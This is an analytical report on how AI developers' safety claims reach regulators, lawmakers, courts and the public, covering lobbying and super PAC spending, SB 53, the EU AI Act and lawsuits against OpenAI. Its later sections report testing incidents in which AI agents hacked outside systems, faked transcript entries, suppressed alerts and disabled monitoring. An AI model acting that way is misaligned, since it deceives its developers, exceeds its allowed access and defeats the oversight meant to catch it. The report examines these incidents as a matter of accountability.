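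The same reasoning could apply to an AI company that hid a bad test result behind a reassuring statement. The SEC would need someone to bring it the result, or a reason to demand the company's records. A settlement might also come long after the model had been replaced, since the SEC took almost four years to settle with Boeing and Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 in about ten weeks.

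## How lobbying carries safety claims into the making of rules

The SEC can punish a false safety claim only after a company has made it, often years later. Lobbyists bring safety claims to lawmakers who are still writing the rules. A lawmaker who accepts a claim may write a law that depends on it, and the law can stay in force after the evidence has changed. For example, lawmakers who believe developers' own safety frameworks work well will probably require companies to publish and follow them. Lawmakers who doubt this are more likely to want outside audits or licences.

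### How claims reach lawmakers

| Route | What the public can see | Who checks the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Testimony | Usually all of it | Legislators can ask questions, and knowingly lying to Congress is a crime |
| Replies to consultations | Usually the full text | Agency staff and any critic who reads it |
| Suggested wording for a bill | The bill, but rarely who drafted each passage | Legislative staff, and opponents if they notice it |
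| Private briefings | The topic and the institution, in federal filings | Only the people in the room |
| Campaign spending | The ads and the group behind them, but not every donor | Nobody has to |
| Voluntary accords | The text | Whoever the company picks as its evaluator |

Even the public routes have weak checks on safety claims. An executive who testifies that the company's safeguards are adequate is giving an opinion, and a prosecutor would have to prove that the executive didn't believe it. Replies to consultations often rely on unreviewed preprints.

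Private briefings are the hardest to check. Companies that lobby the federal government file quarterly reports on their spending, the topics they lobbied on, and the agencies or houses of Congress they contacted. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examines a sample of these reports each year to see whether lobbyists can document what they reported, but it does not check whether they told officials the truth.

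The reports also don't show whether a company supported or opposed any part of a bill, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out. OpenAI's listed topics for July to September 2026 included cybersecurity assessments of frontier models and oversight of AI safety, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. Readers can't tell from this whether OpenAI wanted more assessments or fewer.

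### What companies spend on lobbying

The amounts in this table come from federal filings, as reported in Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) and two Axios reports, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

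| Company | Quarter | Federal lobbying | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | July–September 2026 | $5.9 million | $7.1 million in January–March |
| Google | April–June 2026 | $3.57 million | $2.9 million in January–March |
| Nvidia | July–September 2026 | $2.15 million | $640,000 in all of 2024 |
| Anthropic | July–September 2026 | $2.11 million | $3.1 million in all of 2025 |
| OpenAI | July–September 2026 | $1.53 million | $1 million in January–March |

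Nvidia uses a different legal definition of lobbying from Anthropic and OpenAI, so its figure isn't strictly comparable with theirs. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* puts the three companies' combined spending for the quarter at about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier, but the three amounts in the table add up to $5.79 million.

These sums are small for companies of this size, but they buy a lot of contact with officials. These five companies and Microsoft paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter, according to Issue One, which campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics.

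The companies want different things from Washington, but all have a lot at stake. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that the companies were trying to prevent tougher regulation and influence rules on data centres and the testing of advanced models. In June 2026, the Commerce Department showed every developer that the government could restrict model releases by imposing export controls on Anthropic, which had to take models offline and negotiate.

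### Money in elections

AI companies and their investors spend far more on elections. Much of the money goes through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they act independently of candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors before the 2026 midterm elections. Two rival networks got most of the attention. Their fundraising totals come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, and their spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

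| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Anthropic, Dario Amodei and other safety advocates |
| Aim | Light national rules | Stricter oversight |
| Raised before the election | $125 million | $80 million, half from Anthropic |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
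| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The table shows that the money in these two networks is not all against regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was therefore wrong about them when he told Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Meta has also announced $65 million for state races through two committees of its own.

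Both networks obscure the sources of some of their funding. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog alleges broke disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Public First's network has received millions from donors whose names aren't public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Anthropic stipulated that its gift to a nonprofit linked to Public First couldn't pay for election work, as Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. But such a gift can still free up other donors' money for elections.

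Most of the ads are about jobs, immigration or the candidate's character and make no checkable safety claim. The spending mainly affects which lawmakers take office and how risky they think it is to sponsor a bill. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law. In a Democratic primary for Congress, which Bores lost in June, the network spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him.

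Bores lost even though almost twice as much of this money was spent for him as against him, so his defeat is weak evidence that AI money decides elections. Leading the Future's better record elsewhere is also weak evidence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. It spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then came out in favor of state AI rules that its funders opposed. Attacking Bores also cost the group a planned second donation of $25 million, which Brockman withdrew after OpenAI employees protested.

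The money may still matter in Congress, where blocking a bill is much easier than passing one. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, said after the election that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate, which means a group that wants no new law needs only 41 senators on its side.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California took almost 20 months and two bills to pass its frontier AI law. Scott Wiener, a state senator whom Public First later helped elect to Congress, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. His first draft would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and certify compliance to a new state regulator, under penalty of perjury.

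| Change | Who wanted it | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024: the state can no longer seek civil penalties for poor precautions unless harm has occurred or is imminent | Anthropic | Safety science is too new for officials to know which precautions work |
| August 2024: the bill loses its new regulator, the Frontier Model Division | Anthropic | Officials might require the wrong measures |
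| September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes the bill | Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed it | Newsom said that rules for only the largest models could give "a false sense of security" |
| September 2025: the successor, SB 53, loses its requirement for outside audits from 2030 | Technology companies had fought similar audits in other bills | They considered the audits too burdensome |

In a July 2024 letter to Wiener, Anthropic argued that the state should hold developers responsible for catastrophes that resulted from poor precautions, and leave them free to experiment with safety methods until then. Anthropic found even its own lists of required controls too rigid, which supports part of this argument. But the change also protected Anthropic from penalties, and a penalty after a catastrophe comes too late to help the victims. After the bill was amended, Amodei told Newsom that its benefits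 "likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain.

OpenAI argued that SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive companies out of California, and that the federal government should regulate frontier AI instead. In his veto message, Newsom objected, however, that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which also concentrates on the largest models, so that focus was probably not his main objection to SB 1047.

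The version of SB 1047 that Newsom vetoed would have required a yearly outside audit from 2026. SB 53's summer draft postponed the first audit to 2030, and legislators removed the requirement altogether before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September. California publishes every version of a bill and a list of its supporters and opponents, but not who requested each amendment. Outsiders can therefore see that the audit requirement was removed, but they can't prove who asked for the change.

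The remaining provisions rely mainly on companies writing, publishing and following their own frameworks. The law is thus based on a claim companies often make, that developers are best placed to choose their own safeguards.

New York followed a similar course. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reported that the RAISE Act was awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's signature and would ban the release of "high-risk models". Hochul signed it in December after agreeing on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text much closer to SB 53.

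### The White House accord

A voluntary accord can shape later laws without going through a legislature. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text, in which each company promises to:

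- monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that they don't hack or access systems in unintended ways
- empower an internal team to check that these controls work
- have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the same controls
- give an independent committee of its board responsibility for oversight and for seeing that problems are fixed.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

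The signatories left most of the difficult questions open. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that they didn't agree on a common auditor or a testing method. In their four promises, they also didn't specify how much access the auditor gets, how quickly a company must fix a problem, or whether the public will see the results. The auditor reports to the board committee.

The outside check is weaker than it sounds because the auditor assesses only whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. A company with a weak monitoring system could pass if the system worked as designed. To judge whether the controls were good enough, the auditor would need a standard other than the company's own intentions.

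The companies plan to meet and write such standards themselves. Competition law can make that risky, because rivals who agree on how to run their businesses may be accused of collusion. OpenAI's lobbying filing for the same quarter listed antitrust protection for competitors that share information. This protection could help companies warn one another about dangerous behaviour, but it could also help them agree on a standard that suits them all.

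OpenAI has since linked its programme of outside assessors to the accord. But more than two weeks before the signing, OpenAI and Anthropic had both pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, so the accord probably had little to do with their programmes. A new outside audit at Google, Meta, Nvidia or xAI would be better evidence of its effect.

The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress did so without filling the gaps, the law would require companies to hire an auditor but still let them decide what the auditor measures.

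### The case against new rules

Opponents of regulation make safety claims too. Andreessen, one of Leading the Future's main funders, wrote in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because AI could prevent deaths from causes such as disease and car crashes. On this view, a regulator who delays a useful model is responsible for the deaths it would have prevented.

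Leading the Future makes a more political argument. It called the RAISE Act an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws that would slow American progress" and help China win the race for AI leadership. Hunt says the group wants a national framework that protects consumers "without ceding America's technological future to extreme ideological gatekeepers".

These arguments are more convincing against some rules than others. A law that held back a medical model for a year could lead to deaths, and companies would waste effort complying with 50 conflicting state laws. But a duty to publish a safety framework delays almost nothing. The accord's signatories also promised to carry out their controls and audits "regardless of whether this is required", so they can't easily argue that a law requiring the same steps would make them lose the race with China. They could still object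 to the paperwork and lawsuits the law would bring.

### Why companies ask for rules

Some companies ask for regulation, and people disagree about why. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation normally ends up this way, and that established companies often use rules to keep competitors out.

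The design of SB 53 is evidence against the simplest version of this charge. Its heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Amodei replied to Sacks that Anthropic had supported exempting smaller companies. The largest companies also aren't pushing together for regulation, since Meta and OpenAI's president have funded opponents of it.

But a revenue threshold doesn't remove the advantage of size. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a company that has just reached $500 million, but about 0.015% for Anthropic at its recent rate of $68 billion a year. The accord carries a greater risk of capture than SB 53, because six large companies intend to write standards that lawmakers might later impose on everyone.

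Companies may also support one law to avoid a stricter or conflicting one. OpenAI wants only federal regulation, and in August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Build American AI, an affiliate of Leading the Future, announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a federal law that would override state laws. A single set of rules would reduce companies' costs. But if a federal law needs 60 votes in the Senate, blocking state laws first could leave the country with no rules for years. A company that wanted national rules for their own sake could show it by backing a specific federal bill at least as strict as the state laws it would replace.

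Sincere concern is the hardest motive to prove, because a company known for safety also profits from appearing sincere. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is weak evidence of sincerity, since the company already published a safety framework and system cards. Its donations to Public First cost more, but they also help its reputation. Amodei's request in November for the federal government to have the power to halt dangerous models is better evidence, because the government could use that power against Anthropic. But after the export controls in June, Anthropic might prefer a power with clear legal limits to another sudden order from the Commerce Department.

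## Regulators and courts that can compel evidence

Regulators and courts can obtain evidence that a developer would rather keep private. They can question people under oath, impose penalties and issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or testify. A developer can't lawfully ignore a subpoena, though it can decline to answer a journalist, end an evaluator's engagement or keep a paper from peer reviewers. Most of these legal powers are old and apply to any business, but the European Union, California and New York have added duties written for frontier developers.

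### What the new laws require

The EU's AI Act sets special duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. A Code of Practice explains how developers can comply. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for laboratory staff, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it must demonstrate compliance another way and may face more requests for information.

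The Code's central document is the model report, which a company gives to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, by the time it releases a model. The report contains much of the same information as a system card, but the company must also explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. thezvi found this kind of explanation missing from Anthropic's biology verdict. The AI Office is entitled to it, though the public may see only a summary.

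Under the Code, signatories should also bring in independent evaluators for each new frontier model unless it qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The evaluators should get adequate access, which may include a version with minimal safeguards. The Code recommends giving them at least 20 business days, whereas SecureBio had four with Astra.

California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. Every three months, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act is similar but requires more detailed frameworks and faster incident reports. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's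 *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

| Law | Main duties | Who gets the evidence | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Assess and reduce systemic risk, submit model reports, report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | The AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, fines 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework, report critical incidents within 15 days (24 hours if lives are at risk), make no misleading statements | The public, and the state's Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
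| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53, with incident reports within 72 hours | The public, and an office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | 1 January 2027 |

At Anthropic's recent rate of revenue, a $1 million penalty equals about eight minutes of revenue, while a penalty of 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion.

### Who decides whether a claim is true

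In the EU, the Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company can challenge these decisions in the EU's courts. The Commission doesn't approve models before release, but it is one of very few institutions with the power to decide for itself whether a model is safe enough. It has had these enforcement powers only since August 2026, and it doesn't have to announce its requests for information, so outsiders may not hear about the early ones.

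Under California's SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services collects incident reports, and only the attorney general can sue a company for penalties. A judge would then decide whether the company broke the law. No California official approves a model or a framework.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. If Anthropic calls a risk "low" and is wrong, a judge would ask whether it had reasonable grounds, much as in a securities case about an opinion, and the company could win without anyone establishing how large the risk was.

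### When a company writes the rule it has to follow

SB 53 legally requires a company to follow its own framework, whereas before 2026 a developer that broke its framework mainly risked criticism. But the law also makes a company with precise promises easier to sue than one with vague promises.

Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late in 2024. If SB 53 had applied then, a prosecutor could have proved a violation from the dates alone. OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and to enforce that promise a prosecutor would need experts to argue about what is sufficient. A company can also change its promises, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

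Defenders of this approach reply that fixed technical standards would quickly become outdated. Anthropic had to drop several of its own numerical rules, and a statute is much harder to amend than a company policy. The company supported SB 53 partly because the law relies on disclosure rather than technical requirements, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The risk of outdated standards is a good reason not to write particular tests into a law, but a weaker reason to let a company leave its own thresholds undefined, because the company can update a precise threshold as easily as a vague one.

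Within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating it. The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026 and the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold, but applied the associated safeguards anyway. OpenAI's framework also requires special safeguards against misalignment for models with high cybersecurity risk, and the group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these in place before the release, as Fortune (2026) reported.

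OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In its safety report on the model, the company said it needed the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for a long time. Releasing the model without those safeguards would be a breach under the Midas Project's reading but could have been compliant under OpenAI's.

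OpenAI published its interpretation of the framework alongside the model whose release depended on that interpretation. It may have meant this all along, but an outsider could not have known that from the framework alone. The ambiguity also makes it easier for OpenAI to argue that it acted reasonably. The Midas Project's claim remains an allegation, and the group can't enforce SB 53 itself. Fortune (2026) reported that in July, after the Hugging Face attack, other experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same kind of safeguard for models it uses internally.

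### Which incidents companies must report

SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers the omission a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The law's definitions help explain the gap. A company must report an incident if loss of control over a model or theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) causes death or injury. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody has reported that the attack caused any of this.

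The remaining category, a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, is a closer fit because some of the agents had faked entries in their transcripts. But the deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law excludes behaviour in tests designed to provoke deception, though this exclusion may not apply because OpenAI's test was about hacking. A lawyer could argue either side of whether the incident qualifies, so the definition is a poor basis for a 15-day deadline.

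The EU Code covers more kinds of incident, including serious cybersecurity breaches, which signatories must report within five days. They must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports must analyze the root cause, so they could go further than METR and Redwood's report, which didn't cover training.

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market, so OpenAI could argue that the Act didn't apply to the research prototype involved in the Hugging Face attack.

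These deadlines also apply to reports to regulators, not to victims. If SB 53 had covered the Medicare intrusion, which OpenAI had documented by 12 August, OpenAI would have had to tell California's emergency office by 27 August, two weeks before the Australian agency learned of it. But the law would not have required it to tell Australia.

### Whistleblowers

Regulators have to know what evidence to ask for, and employees can tell them. Kodama and Chen describe two kinds of whistleblower protection in California. Employees who assess or manage risk can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. All employees can report what they reasonably believe to be a legal violation, including a breach of the company's published framework or a misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

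Employers may not retaliate against employees who go to the attorney general, federal authorities, or a manager or colleague with the authority to act. Large developers must also give risk staff an anonymous internal channel for reports, with monthly updates on what the company is doing about them.

The provisions for risk staff would probably not have protected Jacob Coxon for his post on X if he had stayed at Anthropic, because he didn't manage risk and wasn't writing to an authority. He was also warning mainly about the future, not reporting a violation. An employee with a document or a test result has a safer route. For example, an OpenAI employee who can't speak freely to Apollo's embedded team could take evidence of a violation straight to the attorney general.

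Since August 2026, employees whose contracts fall under EU law have had enforceable protection when they report AI Act violations. The AI Office accepts reports through an online tool. Signatories to the Code also promise not to retaliate and to remind staff of their protections every year.

### What investigators have obtained

California has used its power to compel evidence most forcefully. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He also sought information about other cybersecurity incidents.

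The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI answered Bonta's subpoena with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If the allegations are true, Bonta got less information about the attack by subpoena than METR and Redwood got by invitation. A company that receives a subpoena can object, redact and delay until a judge orders it to comply, while one that invites investigators is at least willing to have them there.

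According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta has called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which could give the impression of 80 similar hacks. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the incidents were reported by the company and are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Outsiders can't tell how many were serious until someone publishes the list.

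An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can demand documents and sworn testimony, but it normally keeps what it collects confidential. If it finds that a company has deceived people for the first time, it can usually only order the company not to do so again, with fines if the company breaks the order.

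Legislators can put evidence on the public record, but they can't rule that a company broke the law. METR has testified to Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or try to restrain the models through prompts, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). Readers can weigh that testimony against a developer's claim that it monitors its models closely. Legislators generally can't force witnesses in another country to appear, so an Australian committee that wants to question OpenAI's engineers in San Francisco needs the company's cooperation.

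Attorneys general from fifteen states also jointly demanded more openness from OpenAI after the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The office says in the announcement that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, but the company says the prototype was never meant for release. Official statements can contain errors, and a demand letter does not establish facts as a formal finding would.

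### How a court tests a safety claim

In a civil lawsuit, the judge first decides whether the plaintiff has the right to sue, and then whether the alleged conduct, if it happened, would break the law. If the case goes forward, both sides can demand internal documents and question witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. At trial, the plaintiff usually has to show only that its version is more likely true than not.

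Two cases filed in San Francisco within a week of each other illustrate the process. On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They want a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and argue that the companies have created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community's health or enjoyment of property.

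California lets private parties sue under its unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property, so the nonprofits first have to show that the companies' conduct caused them such a loss. According to the National Herald's *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants, seek halt to development*, the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with harms from AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this part of the case isn't far-fetched.

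The nonprofits' evidence includes the companies' own warnings. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* mentions that Dario Amodei suggested a 25% chance that AI development could lead to disaster. A court can use such statements to establish that a company knew about a danger. But Amodei's number is a forecast about AI as a whole, so it can't show that a particular model is out of control. The nonprofits also cite real incidents, which are better evidence about present safeguards. Most defendants could reply, though, that they had no part in the worst incident.

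A freeze on development may be harder to get than a favourable finding. A judge who imposed one on five companies would have to weigh the benefits the public might lose and decide what evidence would justify lifting the order. Florida, which sued OpenAI in June over harm to ChatGPT users, made a narrower request in September, asking the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want penalties and an order barring OpenAI from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

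California's suit against OpenAI tests safety claims more directly, because Attorney General Bonta alleges that the company misled the public about its monitoring and the security of its test environments. The cover of his complaint cites the unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. As attorney general, he doesn't have to show that his office lost money. His allegations were unproven when he filed them, and the public record supports some better than others.

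| Allegation | What is already public | What the court would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The Hugging Face attack was foreseeable | OpenAI's own report says that agents reached the internet in May and that staff noticed | Whether OpenAI should have stopped the tests |
| OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards | In July it called its test environment "highly isolated" | Whether this and earlier assurances were likely to deceive people |
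| OpenAI broke its own internal policies | Little, because outsiders haven't seen most of them | What the policies required and what staff did |
| OpenAI obstructed the investigation | Two conflicting descriptions of its cooperation | What the subpoenas required and what OpenAI withheld |

Discovery could establish some of the facts. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its August conference talk, OpenAI said its own staff had made the connection. Internal messages from 17 to 20 July would probably show which version is right. But the public might not see them, because judges often let companies keep sensitive documents confidential and many cases settle before trial.

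OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. This response could help OpenAI argue that its conduct was normal for the industry. It is a weaker answer to the charge of deception, because competitors having the same problem would not make a misleading assurance more accurate.

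A company can be negligent even if it follows normal practice. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case in which a court blamed a tugboat's owner for not carrying a working radio, even though most tugs didn't have one. A radio was cheap compared with the cargo that was lost. The judge, Learned Hand, later turned this reasoning into a formula, under which a defendant is negligent if a precaution costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose better monitoring costs $20 million and would prevent an accident that has a 1% chance of causing $5 billion of damage. The expected loss is $50 million, so a careful company would pay for the monitoring.

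The California suit doesn't depend on negligence, but people injured by a future accident could use this rule. Kierans and colleagues argue that the rule also gives voluntary safety standards some legal force, because a court can treat them as evidence of what reasonable care requires. A developer that rejected a widely accepted standard might have to explain why in court. The probability would be the hardest part of the formula to prove, because it depends on the same disputed tests as the developer's safety claims.

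Bonta is asking for up to $2,500 from each defendant per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation by OpenAI's foundation and another by its business, the total would be at most $400,000. But a court could count many more violations. California won $302 million from Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants because the courts treated many thousands of misleading communications as separate violations. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices, which could cost it far more than the fines.

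He has also used OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including its October report that internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Courts need such evidence, but other developers may decide it is safer to publish less. Mandatory reporting reduces that temptation because withholding the information would be illegal.

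Developers can also go to court to resist mandatory disclosure. In December 2025, xAI sued to block a California law that makes companies reveal information about their training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). SB 53 may be easier to defend against such a challenge because it lets companies redact trade secrets from their published documents if they describe and justify the redactions. They must keep the unredacted information for five years, so an investigator with a subpoena can still ask for it.

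## One claim followed through the channels

Between August and November 2026, Anthropic's claim that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research went through a risk report, several system cards, a stock-market filing, an outside evaluation and the press. Anthropic made the claim in August, with some doubt. By November METR, which had spent eleven weeks with the company's data, thought the doubling might already have happened in July.

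### What would count as a doubling

The claim concerns the threshold for automated AI research in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) breaks the threshold into two conditions. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, its overall capabilities improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating the research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs. Cotra works at METR but was writing for herself, and she had not worked on METR's study of Anthropic or seen its unredacted version.

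On this summary, Anthropic could cross the threshold without proving either condition, because it only has to expect a doubling and AI only has to be a plausible cause. The baseline is more demanding, since the company has to compare today's pace with its fastest earlier period, not its average.

Crossing the threshold would trigger Anthropic's promises to delay and could require it to commission a full outside review of a risk report. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. The worry behind these measures is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build the next one sooner and people have less and less time to check the results.

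### The August risk report

Anthropic published its risk report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. SiliconANGLE quotes the company describing the threshold as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". Anthropic said it had not met this threshold but was "less confident in this assessment" than before. One reason, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary with the same title as the report, was that models scored so highly on the company's best task-based tests that the tests could no longer measure how much better a new model was.

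Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged, and that the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster. Anthropic did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of that research, and it kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low".

METR had already criticised Anthropic's reasoning on this subject in its May review of the February risk report. It objected that Anthropic had missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. It also found the staff survey that Anthropic cited too small and too crudely worded to be very informative, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because its own later tests indicated that the model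 couldn't do research by itself in key fields. In August, Anthropic addressed acceleration short of full automation.

METR then read the public and private versions of the August report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an Associated Press story. Outside readers could not have known this in August. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had found the document mildly reassuring, assuming the company wasn't "silently omitting the worst of it". Anthropic may have left things out to protect secrets rather than to mislead, but readers of the public version would still have underestimated the acceleration.

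Most reporters paid more attention to other parts of the report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) led with an unreleased model and the higher rating for misalignment risk before mentioning faster research. The Next Web presented the chapter on chemical and biological weapons as more serious than either of Axios' subjects. Benzinga did put the early signs of acceleration in its headline.

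### Higher figures in later documents

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, almost six weeks into METR's study. The company again found no sustained doubling caused by AI. According to thezvi, the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in that card and about 1.7 times in a later card for Claude Haiku 5.5.

"At least 1.5" is evidence that the acceleration is real, but it only weakly supports the claim that the acceleration is below 2. Anthropic would need an upper limit to show that.

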